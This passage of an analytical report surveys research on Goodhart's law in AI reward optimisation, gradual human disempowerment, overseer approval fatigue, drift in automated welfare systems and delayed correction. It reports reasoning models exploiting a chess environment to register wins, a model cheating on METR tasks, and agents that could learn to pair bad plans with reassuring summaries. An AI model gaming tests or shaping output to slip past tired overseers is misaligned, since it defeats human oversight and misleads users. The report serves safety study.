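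Majka and El-Mhamdi also found a case that complicates the rule about tails. They linked a power-law error to the goal, so that large errors tend to come with poor results. Harder selection then drives the expected goal to its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter with a tail parameter of 3, and to a sixteenth with a parameter of 5. This is one constructed example, but it shows that a somewhat lighter tail does not guarantee a better outcome when error and goal depend on each other.

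Developers of language models face a version of this problem. They often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. To limit the effect of the reward model's errors, they penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure unrelated to this report's sense of "divergence". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this penalty works depends on the reward model's error. If the error has a light tail and is independent of the goal, the penalty works, and relaxing it makes the model ever more useful. If the error has a heavy tail, the model can get an arbitrarily high reward while barely changing its behaviour and becoming no more useful. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation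 is wasted, not that it causes harm.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would wildly overrate. Producing the best text they found in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, while adding a large amount of KL divergence. These results are mildly reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, the models were small, and Kwa and colleagues think errors in practice are probably not independent of the goal.

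Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down everything people want from a general-purpose AI, so nobody can know the shape of the error's tail or find the breaking point in advance. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation. Their argument about the breaking point is persuasive. But not knowing the tail's shape justifies caution without showing that the tail is heavy, and the few measurements by Kwa and colleagues mostly suggest that it is light.

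### Why the turn comes where it does

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) offer a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. In the simple environments they study, every possible way of behaving is a point in a solid with flat faces, and every reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the system as far as it can in the direction of its reward.

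Imagine someone in a room with slanted walls whose goal is to get as far north as possible, but whose metric rewards progress in a direction 60 degrees east of north. Every ten metres walked in that direction adds ten to the metric and five to the goal. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. The only way to raise the metric further is to follow the wall south-east. Ten metres along the wall adds 2.6 to the metric and takes 7.1 from the goal.

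As long as the angle between metric and goal is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch from a point inside the room improves both. Each wall after that changes the direction of travel and may turn the walker away from the goal, though this is less likely when the angle is smaller. Progress on the metric also slows at every wall, which can serve as a warning. Karwowski and colleagues proved that training can avoid losing progress towards the goal if it stops once the metric's gain per unit of movement falls below a threshold. That threshold depends on the largest angle the developers think possible. For the walker, it is sin 60°, or 0.87. The gain per unit of movement drops from 1 to 0.26 at the wall, so the walker should stop there.

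The experiments used small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. Each world had a randomly drawn true reward, which was mixed with a second random reward to make ten proxies of varying accuracy. Over 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Stopping early prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% is weak evidence of how often real metrics fail, because people don't design real metrics by mixing in random numbers.

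A small angle between the proxy and the true reward does not always prevent the worst outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world in which a system must pass through an unpleasant step to reach something valuable. Suppose the step has a true reward of −1, the goal has a true reward of 20, and the system can reach the goal about once in a hundred moves. If the proxy mistakenly gives the step a reward of 1, the system collects more proxy reward by staying on the step forever than by going on to the goal. This happens because the set of reachable outcomes is so flat that a slight change in the reward's direction moves the optimum to the opposite corner. People then lose 1 on every move, which is the worst result available, but the loss never exceeds that.

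### What happened with language models

The best-known measurements are from 2022, when Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the truth. They trained other reward models on its verdicts, optimised a language model against those proxies and checked what the gold model made of the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed two curves:

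- d(α − βd) when the language model wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best;
- d(α − β ln d) when they trained the language model by reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. In the first, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Both curves then keep falling indefinitely, but they describe a limited range of measurements and are weak evidence about what happens far outside it. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary of the study, larger reward models and more training data made the decline less steep.

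The study's main weakness is that it used a model, the gold model, as its ground truth. If the gold model and the proxy both overrated an answer in the same way, the study could not detect the error. The curves therefore measure how two models' scores diverge under optimisation, which may differ from how a model's scores diverge from human judgement.

In later work, AI systems exploited tests outright. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. When the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

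In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models from the vending simulation. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours, about 24 times as long, when it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust, so the ratio is not a reliable measure of the gap, but it shows how much a headline result can depend on whether somebody checks how the model got its answer. The lower figure also corrects only for the cheating that METR found.

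### From pressure to years

In Gao and colleagues' curves, and in about a fifth of the cases in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, performance on the goal gets worse as optimisation pressure rises. The theorems show that this can happen and under what conditions. None of these studies measures how the gap changes over calendar time. "Time" in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no units, and the other studies measure pressure by how selective the optimiser is or how far it has moved from its starting point. The chess experiment and METR's two figures each describe a gap at one date, which cannot show a trend.

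Estimating how quickly the gap grows over time requires a guess about how fast optimisation pressure increases. Suppose developers start by choosing the best of 1,000 candidates and double the number every six months, so that after five years they choose from about a million. With normal distributions and the same variances as before, the best score rises from about 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations. The gap is a fifth of that, so it grows by only half in five years. If the error instead has the heavier tail of the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the same search makes the largest error grow about sixteenfold over five years, doubling every 15 months.

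Metrics can also improve in those five years. If larger reward models and more data keep flattening the decline, as they did in 2022, the gap at a given level of pressure should shrink. Whether the gap grows from one year to the next will depend on whether optimisation pressure increases faster than metrics improve.

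## Does society lose the power to correct, or does it push back?

At the telephone company, the point of no return stayed at 64 points all year, but in practice it could move. Suppose that, once the AI system is running the complaints desk, a few of the old staff leave the trade each month, and every departure makes a new desk more expensive to build. From month 3, the point of no return falls by three points a month while the gap grows by five. The gap then reaches the point of no return at about 47 points, roughly eight and a half months into the year. The correction window shrinks from nine months to just over five and a half, so the response, which takes eight months, comes too late.

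Even if the managers held the gap at 34 points from month 6 onwards, the point of no return would fall to that level in month 13.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could lose the means of correction in a similar way. The term means a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that happens in small steps, without a sudden takeover. Companies, governments and individuals can cause this loss just by continuing to choose AI over people wherever it does the work better or more cheaply, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

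### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies, governments and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think this has two causes. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody demands it. A state that has to compete economically, for example, needs educated workers, so it builds schools. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is probably the more important cause, and that it is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

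In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Most of the money in the economy therefore passes through ordinary people's hands, and a company that wants some of it has to make something they will buy. Dictatorships also depend on people, because police officers can refuse orders and soldiers whose families are suffering can stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.

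AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, including the new jobs that automation would otherwise create. A company that insisted on close human oversight would then lose business to one that didn't, and a government that relied on human officials and soldiers would worry about falling behind its rivals. People would also have less reason to train for work that AI might soon take, so fewer could take it back later.

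The next premise is that institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive media, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. In culture, the damage has always been limited because ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. That limit no longer applies if AI systems can create and spread ideas without human help. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, accepts this point about culture.

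People might get richer throughout the early stages. Suppose human workers earn 60 of every 100 units an economy produces. If their income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, they earn 120 units out of 2,000, or 6%. Anyone who judges the change by household income will think it a success, although people now have much less say in what the economy produces. Wage trends may also provide no warning. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from economists' simulations, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

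### When one institution cannot rescue another

A society that saw its economy serving people less and less could use the state to correct it, for instance by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this could backfire. A government that raises most of its money from its citizens' work has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If most of its money came from taxes on AI companies instead, it would need its citizens much less, even as they came to depend on its payments to live, so the state could also come to serve them less.

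Companies can also use their money to change the rules. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing both policy and public attitudes. AI companies could lobby for laws that let them replace more people, then spend the extra profits on more lobbying. People may well notice the problem, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they would have to act through governments, markets and media that were becoming less responsive to them.

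The same steps can therefore widen the gap and lower the size at which it becomes uncorrectable. When a ministry replaces a thousand officials with an AI system, its decisions may move further from what citizens want, and it loses people who could have refused an order, leaked a document or explained how the work used to be done.

Kulveit and colleagues support this account with reasoning and historical comparisons, but have not measured the process itself. Their figure for the labour share shows that the US economy still depends on human work. The share's stability through a century of automation could equally support the view that people will keep finding new jobs.

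The closest precedent offered is the rentier state, which relies on oil or other outside income and needs little tax from its citizens. People in such states tend to take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But the government still depends on the army, which is why it has to buy its loyalty. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence about a state that has stopped depending on its citizens in one way, but much weaker evidence about one that no longer depends on them at all.

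The argument should be testable as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. If both rose for several years while labour's share fell, that would be early evidence for the economic part of the argument. Testing whether governments had become less responsive would require a separate measure.

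### Overseers who stop looking

A smaller version of this loop could affect the people who supervise AI systems at work. AI agents carry out long tasks with little help, but they often stop to ask a user for permission. After enough requests, users tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this "approval fatigue" to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators get less practice as the machine does more, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

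Mitchell and colleagues' main claim is that the way companies now build and deploy agents wears down the abilities that overseers need. They add that the damage could feed on itself if developers use these approvals to train the next version. A tired overseer's approval looks the same in the data as an alert one's. Some made-up figures show how much information this could destroy:

| Overseer | Approves good plans | Approves bad plans | Advantage of a good plan |
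|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95% | 20% | 75 points |
| Tired | 98% | 80% | 18 points |
| Tired, and bad plans come with a confident, easy summary | 98% | 99% | −1 point |

In the last case, an agent gets a slightly higher reward for a bad plan with a reassuring summary than for a good plan without one. Training would then favour output that people can approve without thinking, which gives them even less practice at judging it.

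Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. The whole loop has not been demonstrated, but they cite measurements of several of its parts. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other research, users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. An early study of brain activity found reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though that is far from showing that they would make worse supervisors. None of this research demonstrates the training step. Doing so would require testing whether a model trained on tired people's approvals is harder to supervise than one trained on alert people's.

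Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives the user documents to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is already running. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because the agents keep changing. Their argument is plausible, but it depends partly on how often overseers find out about their own mistakes, because people can hardly learn from a bad approval without knowing it was bad.

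Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output to detect fading attention in the overseer before it causes a real failure. If the overseer misses a canary, the company can respond with a break, a change of task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such checks also amount to workplace surveillance and are subject to Goodhart's law. Staff who knew when to expect canaries could pass every test by paying attention only then.

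Developers could break the loop by training on AI feedback instead of human approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues note that economic pressure already pushes them to do so. This would keep both people's careful objections and the approvals they give when they are tired out of the training data.

### Drift in welfare offices

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) offers some evidence from real institutions. It follows six automated systems run by US states and counties, using 52 documents to rate each system at two or three points in its life. The six features rated include how well people can appeal, where human judgement enters and who bears the burden when the system wrongly flags someone. That burden falls on the state in a system oriented towards support and on the recipient in one oriented towards control.

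Three of the systems drifted towards control. In 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment fraud. It could accuse claimants without human involvement and demand repayment with a penalty, and it wrongly accused about 40,000 people. One administrative decision had started it, but reversing it took lawsuits, a change in the law and a ruling by the state's Supreme Court. A court did not approve a $20 million settlement until 2024, and even then the system did not return to its original balance.

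New York's labour department adopted a fraud detection system as an emergency measure in 2020, and the system later became permanent. The department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure for state auditors and refused to give them the data they needed to check it. In Illinois, a law built automated assignment into Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. If recipients do not choose a health plan, an algorithm chooses one for them, and they cannot change it after 90 days.

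Dedyaev attributes the drift to what officials can count. This year's budget shows money recovered from suspected fraudsters, but not the evictions or hunger that were avoided. The content platform that measured revenue but not well-being had the same problem, except that here the optimisation happens through budget politics. The explanation fits the two fraud systems best. Officials in Illinois did not rely mainly on punitive figures, and Dedyaev accepts that the mechanism seems to apply to systems that impose sanctions rather than to control in general.

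The other three systems did not drift in this way. Los Angeles County uses a model to predict who is likely to become homeless, and offers those people help. If the prediction is wrong, someone receives help they did not need. The model has no power to punish anyone, and staff treat its output as one input to their decisions. No law ties people's entitlements to it, and researchers evaluate it continuously. Over four years, none of its features moved towards control, even though homelessness in California kept rising while the state spent $24 billion on it between 2018 and 2023.

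Dedyaev's findings also refine the warning about tired overseers. A person who approves a finished decision often provides little real control, but staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score while forming their own judgement. Published data show how often they override the score, and human oversight there stayed in place for nine years. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

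But an arrangement that prevents harmful drift can also preserve the faults a system started with. The Allegheny system barely improved. Families still had no effective appeal, and the same people still bore the harm from its errors.

The study helps show how drift happens but is poor evidence of how often it does. Dedyaev chose each case because it illustrated part of the proposed mechanism, and was the only person to rate them. Quiet changes also leave fewer documents than scandals do. Dedyaev rejects the idea that crises cause the drift partly by describing both fraud systems as products of the pandemic, but Michigan's began in 2013, so that explanation deserves another look.

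Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, gives a more abstract reason to block harmful drift in advance. If a system can reach an unacceptable state, governance that acts only after a violation cannot guarantee that the system will stay out of it. Basir argues that, over unlimited time, the system will reach that state even by an unlikely path. A constant 1% chance per year adds up to about 63% over a century. But later correction can still greatly reduce the risk. If people's corrections halved the chance every year, the total would stay below 2% forever.

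### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control underestimate how hard people will resist. He objects that they include feedback that reinforces the loss but leave out feedback that counteracts it, as a thermostat counteracts a rise in temperature. In his view, they portray people as passively watching society slide towards catastrophe, which he considers unlikely given history.

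His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which labourers destroyed threshing machines. He also points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise early enough to prevent it.

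Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" only for the point at which such responses become powerful enough to change how companies develop and deploy AI, or how governments regulate it, so protest alone does not qualify. He imagines AI companies and the workers who depend on them forming a "loyalist" bloc against people whom AI has excluded or replaced, and he thinks the conflict could turn violent. The outcome is uncertain because a government that suppresses an uprising may end up stronger.

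Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest when they call it global and permanent. The European Union and China have binding rules on AI, while the United States has relied mostly on voluntary ones, and its technology industry holds unusual political power. A country with strong employment protections might absorb job losses that caused upheaval elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that competition between countries limits these differences, because a cautious country risks falling behind. Jedlička gives a good reason to expect disempowerment to unfold differently across countries, but it could still eventually reach all of them.

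His main charge against Kulveit and colleagues is partly unfair, because they do discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken them. A strike matters less to an employer who can use AI workers, and a state with automated surveillance and security forces might stop a revolt before it begins. The two papers disagree most about whether strikes, protests and revolution will still work by the time people want to resist.

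A rough model shows what depends on the timing. Suppose that workers' power to force a change equals the share of jobs that AI has taken, which represents how many people want the change, multiplied by the share of jobs people still do, which represents how much a strike would disrupt:

| Jobs taken by AI | Jobs still done by people | Power to force a change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.21 |
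| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.09 |

In the model, resistance grows until half the jobs are gone, then weakens. If people wait until nearly everyone has a grievance, they will have little leverage left. The model leaves out the vote, which people keep when they lose their jobs, and it leaves out people who act on what they expect to happen. Those people have a motive to resist while they still have leverage, so anticipation is the most valuable part of Jedlička's argument.

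The Luddites fit the model less well than Jedlička might like. They had a motive to resist and skills that the industry had recently needed, but Jedlička says that the direct effect of such movements was often short-lived. Their example shows that people resist, which Kulveit and colleagues do not really deny, but it is poor evidence that resistance succeeds.

### Protest that changes what is deployed

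Recent resistance to AI has ranged from hunger strikes to attempts to poison training data. Jedlička concedes that the protests are still too small to halt the spread of AI but thinks they could grow quickly if grievances go unanswered. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, used strikes and bargaining to contest the use of AI in its industry and demand protective rules. Such pressure works only while the industry still needs human writers.

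The size of a protest may matter less than what it can compel. In Dedyaev's six cases, the amount of outside pressure had no clear relationship to whether a system changed. Some of those cases, together with the dispute at Commonwealth Bank of Australia over its voice bot, show the contrast:

| System | Pressure | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| New York fraud detection | A critical state audit, and a bill that passed one chamber but never reached a vote in the other | Nothing in how the system worked |
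| Allegheny child welfare screening | Nine years of evaluations, an academic audit, a press investigation and federal scrutiny | No feature that Dedyaev rated |
| Michigan fraud detection | Lawsuits, a new law and a Supreme Court ruling | The state partly dismantled it |
| Washington state foster care support | Two laws, passed in 2018 and 2022 | The system kept its supportive purpose and gained funding |
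| Commonwealth Bank voice bot | A union case before a tribunal | The bank reversed the job cuts |

The New York auditors found serious problems but could not order the department to fix them. In Michigan, a court could impose consequences the agency could not ignore. Publicity may have helped in all these cases, but it changed little by itself.

The Washington laws also suggest that pushback is easier when it comes early. Legislators there twice used the ordinary legislative process to strengthen a system that already favoured support. Michigan had to undo an established system after it had harmed tens of thousands of people. One comparison between two very different programmes cannot prove a rule, but it is consistent with the telephone company's case, where repair becomes harder as the old staff leave.

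These successes are partly reassuring for Kulveit and colleagues, because courts, legislatures and unions still had power over the systems and some of them used it. But all of them relied on the kind of human participation that gradual disempowerment would erode. If AI came to draft the laws, prepare the cases and do the staff's work, a successful lawsuit in 2024 would be only modest evidence that a similar one could succeed later.

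### Could AI help people take control back?

People might also use AI itself to push back. In a 2019 comment on Christiano's essay describing a slow loss of control, Carl Shulman argued that the world would not stay halfway between keeping control and losing it. If people had fairly well aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better aligned AI, and with its help they would undo much of the damage, such as social media feeds that manipulate people into clicking. If they had already lost the power to undo it, the loss of control would become nearly total.

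Shulman allowed that AI systems might take over some countries while others solve alignment in time. In his example, AI controls the United States and China, humans still control Japan, and all three survive as states. One country could therefore pass the point of no return while another still had a year to act, though the second would then have a much more dangerous neighbour.

The commenter SoerenMind agreed that the world would probably end up at an extreme, but questioned how it would reach the good one. A somewhat aligned AI might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so people would need to check its solutions. But if people could check them that well, supervising AI would not be so hard, so Shulman's approach would work best where it is least needed. SoerenMind thought each slightly smarter system might instead help people align the next one, but considered it a big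 assumption that this could continue indefinitely.

The same disagreement came up in online exchanges about *Gradual Disempowerment*. A member of the Kulveit group argued that it is mostly companies, states and other organisations that build and deploy AI, rather than individuals, and that these organisations serve people less well than they appear to. AI that faithfully served such an organisation could strengthen it against the public, and the organisation might keep its power longer than people kept theirs. A critic answered that the problem would not be existential if every AI reliably did what its user wanted. People would ask their AI systems what a proposed form of government would lead to, and could choose another if the answer was total human disempowerment.

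Critics also proposed that everyone could own shares in the AI economy, or that the state could tax it. The group doubted that people could easily buy a stake in the whole AI economy, and the tax proposal depends on a government that no longer needs its citizens' work. Another participant observed that people's control is already limited. In a liberal democracy, a majority that wants a particular company to shut down a datacentre cannot reliably force it to, least of all quickly. Accounts that start from full human control therefore overstate how much people have now, and there may be less left to lose before the point of no return.

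So far, halfway states have lasted longer in welfare offices than Shulman's argument would suggest. Michigan ended up with a mixture of support and control, and Allegheny County's system barely changed in nine years. But Shulman had in mind AI that could do alignment research, and neither of these systems could help anyone repair it. His argument may well hold for such AI if people can check its work and the organisations that own it want the repair. A government that no longer depended on its citizens could ask a perfectly obedient AI how to restore their influence, receive a sound plan and not act on it.

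## How late can a correction come and still work?

The telephone company's gap grew by five points every month, so its managers could have worked out by subtraction how long they had to correct it. Other divergences may compound, growing in proportion to their own size, as in the earlier cases of corporate lobbying and tired overseers. The time left then depends on how many more times the divergence can double before it becomes uncorrectable.

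Suppose that people can first detect a divergence at size d and can no longer correct it at size X. In between, it grows at a constant rate g, so that t months after reaching d its size is d × e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. The window is the time it takes to reach X:

window = ln(X/d) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 divided by g, which gives an equivalent formula:

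window = doubling time × log₂(X/d)

The last term is the number of doublings between d and X. If X is 64 times d, there are six doublings, because 64 is 2 to the sixth power. With a doubling time of four months, the window is 24 months, and with a doubling time of one month, it is six months.

This kind of growth is easy to underestimate because the divergence is still only an eighth of X halfway through the 24 months. After 20 months it is half of X, and four months remain. A rule to intervene once the divergence reaches half of X therefore leaves exactly one doubling time before it reaches X, however large X is.

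### Ways to gain time

If better monitoring makes the divergence detectable at half the size, X is 128 times d instead of 64, which adds one doubling and extends the window from 24 months to 28. Doubling X, for instance by keeping more trained staff in reserve, has the same effect. Halving g extends the window much more, to 48 months, because the doubling time rises to eight months. Halving the detectable size extends the window as much as halving g only if the original window is one doubling time, and more only if it is shorter than that.

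Making divergence detectable earlier also helps only if somebody checks for it. Response time is counted from when the divergence becomes detectable, so a new monitor that nobody reads adds as much to the response time as it does to the window for correction.

By the same formula, if the doubling time is four months, a 12-month response spans three doublings, so X has to be more than 8 times d. If the doubling time is one month, the response spans 12 doublings, and X has to be more than 4,096 times d. Better monitoring will rarely provide a factor that large, so when growth is this fast, people have to respond faster or slow it.

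The point of no return may itself be falling, as it does when trained staff leave. If it falls at a constant rate h, the two rates add up:

window = ln(X/d) / (g + h)

X now stands for the point of no return when the divergence becomes detectable. If the point of no return then halves every 12 months while the divergence doubles every four, the window shrinks from 24 months to 18. Even if people held the divergence at size d, the point of no return would fall to d after six halvings, or six years.

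### Growth that does not compound

When a divergence grows by a fixed amount c each month, the window is (X − d)/c. For the telephone company, that is (64 − 19)/5, or nine months. Halving the growth would again double the window, while detecting the divergence at half the size would add just under two months to it.

A second gap also starts at 19 points but doubles every four months. It grows by less than four points in the first month and stays smaller than the first gap for more than four months. Yet it reaches 64 points after seven months, too soon for the company's eight-month response. Anyone who compared the two gaps in the first few months would probably misjudge which was more serious.

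Growth can also level off. Suppose a divergence starts at size 1 and doubles every four months at first, but its growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below a ceiling. If the ceiling is 60 and the point of no return is 64, the divergence never gets there. A correction can then work at any time, although people keep suffering the harm until it comes. With a ceiling of 65, the divergence reaches 64 in about 48 months, instead of the 24 it would take if it kept doubling every four months.

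These cases are hard to tell apart from early measurements. After 12 months, divergence has reached 8 with no ceiling and 7.2 with a ceiling of 60. Ordinary measurement error could hide that difference, and by then half of the 24-month window is gone. A ceiling offers lasting safety only if the point of no return stays above it. If the point of no return halves every 12 months, divergence with a ceiling of 60 reaches it after just under 20 months.

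### Steering by old figures

The formulas so far assume a single repair that removes the cause, as when the telephone company reopens its human complaints desk. Regulators and developers often correct continuously instead, by adjusting penalties or retraining a system as new figures come in. Those figures are always somewhat out of date. A standard equation for this situation is

x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

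Here x(t) is the size of the divergence at time t, and x′(t) is how fast it is changing. Each month the divergence grows by a fraction a of its present size, and people remove a fraction k of the size it had T months earlier. T is the delay between the divergence reaching a given size and the correction based on that size.

Without a delay, any k larger than a will shrink the divergence. With one, a given k works only if T is shorter than

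arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

where arccos gives an angle in radians. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that this limit is always below 1/a. If a × T is 1 or more, no strength of correction will work. Since 1/a is about 1.44 doubling times, the delay has to be under about 5.8 months when the divergence doubles every four months, and under about six weeks when it doubles every month.

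The limit is reached when the gap's growth rate, a, multiplied by the delay equals 1. If the gap doubles every four months, a is about 17% a month. Suppose people apply the weakest correction that could hold the gap steady, which also removes 17% a month, and the gap is rising by one point a month. If their figures are eight months old, the figures are eight points too low, so people remove about 1.4 points too little each month (17% of eight). The gap then rises by 1.4 points a month instead of one, which makes the old figures even less accurate, and the rise keeps accelerating. If the figures are only four months old, the shortfall is 0.7 points a month. This is less than the original rise of one point, so the rise slows and eventually stops.

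A stronger correction stops the creep but can overshoot, because people keep reacting to a large gap after it has gone. The table shows the trade-off at a four-month doubling time:

| Strength of correction (k ÷ a) | Time to halve the gap if there were no delay | Longest delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 4.3 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 3.5 months |
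| 5 | 1 month | 1.6 months |
| 10 | 13 days | 26 days |

A correction can still work after a delay near 5.8 months only if it is barely stronger than the growth, and such a correction would take years to make much difference. An institution that wants to halve the gap in a few months needs a much shorter delay.

This test is separate from the window. If a single repair removes the cause, an eight-month response fits easily into a 24-month window. But an institution that can only keep adjusting to eight-month-old figures cannot control the same divergence, however strongly it adjusts. Even a short enough delay does not guarantee success, because the divergence grows unchecked until the first correction arrives. With a five-month delay, it reaches 2.4 times its detectable size by then, and it must still be below the point of no return.

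### What the trend can add

People can do better by also looking at the trend. A gap of ten points calls for a stronger response if it was five points last month than if it was fifteen. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) studied how much this information can help. They considered all linear time-invariant rules, which can combine present and past readings in any way, as long as the method stays the same over time and doubling the readings doubles the response.

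For a single compounding quantity, the delay limit for even the best such rule is 2/a, as Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist note in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018). That is twice the limit for a rule that uses only the latest figure, or about 11.5 months at a four-month doubling time. Middleton and Miller found a rule that can come as close to the limit as desired, but warned that it is "not intended as a practical controller", because it may work poorly when there are small errors. For systems with several growing parts, Ringh and colleagues say that finding the exact limit is generally an unsolved problem.

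The limit is lower when a correction makes matters worse before it makes them better. For example, the telephone company might have to take its best staff off calls to train new recruits. If this initial dip has a time scale of m months, the limit falls from 2/a to 2/a − 2m. When m is 2, the limit falls from 11.5 months to 7.5, and as m approaches 5.8, the limit approaches zero.

These limits apply to a rule that has to work for every delay up to the maximum, which people need if they don't know how long their response will take. If they know the delay, they can forecast. Kunisch and Rodrigues propose estimating the present state from measurements, projecting it forward by the length of the delay, and basing the correction on that projection. The projection includes corrections already on their way. Without this, people who see no improvement yet may order the same correction several times.

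A good forecast can in principle make up for delays beyond 2/a, but forecast errors also compound. If people assume a doubling time of four months and the true figure is three, their 12-month forecast will predict eightfold growth instead of sixteenfold. A correction based on that forecast will be half the size it needs to be, even if it arrives on schedule.

### When a late correction is too forceful

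A delayed correction can cause trouble even when the divergence has stopped growing by itself. Suppose the telephone company's gap is ten points and would stay there if nobody did anything. Each month, the managers remove a fixed share of the gap as it was three months earlier:

| Month | Gap if they remove 10% | Gap if they remove 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | −10 |
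| 6 | 4.3 | −12.5 |
| 8 | 3.0 | −5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 15 |

The forceful correction eliminates the gap in two months, but the managers keep correcting because their reports still show a ten-point gap. By month 6 the error has reversed, and the service is better than the metric indicates. Staff might, for example, be keeping solved complaints open for fear of closing them too early. The managers correct this error too late as well, and after a year the original gap has returned and is 50% larger.

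If the gap does not grow on its own, it settles only if the delay is below π/(2k). That is about 16 months for a correction of 10% a month and about three months for one of 50%. The managers in the example are just over the three-month limit because they act only once a month, which adds about half a month to the average age of their figures. Anyone who checks at intervals, like the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, faces a similar added delay.

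Itkin's May 2026 preprint, *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, applies this mathematics to an institution that punishes bad behaviour. Members of a population choose between conforming and "radical" behaviour, which brings a larger benefit but risks a penalty. The chance of a penalty depends on an alarm based on how common radical behaviour was some time ago. Without a delay, the population settles where the expected penalty equals the extra benefit. With a delay, it settles only if the delay is below π/(2b), where b is how strongly behaviour reacts to a small change in the alarm.

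The critical delay is shorter when the institution switches more sharply from tolerance to punishment. In Itkin's worked example it is 0.47 time units, and doubling the sharpness would cut it to about 0.25. Beyond the critical delay, radical behaviour rises and falls in a cycle. Itkin proves that for this type of response the cycle starts small and grows gradually as the delay lengthens.

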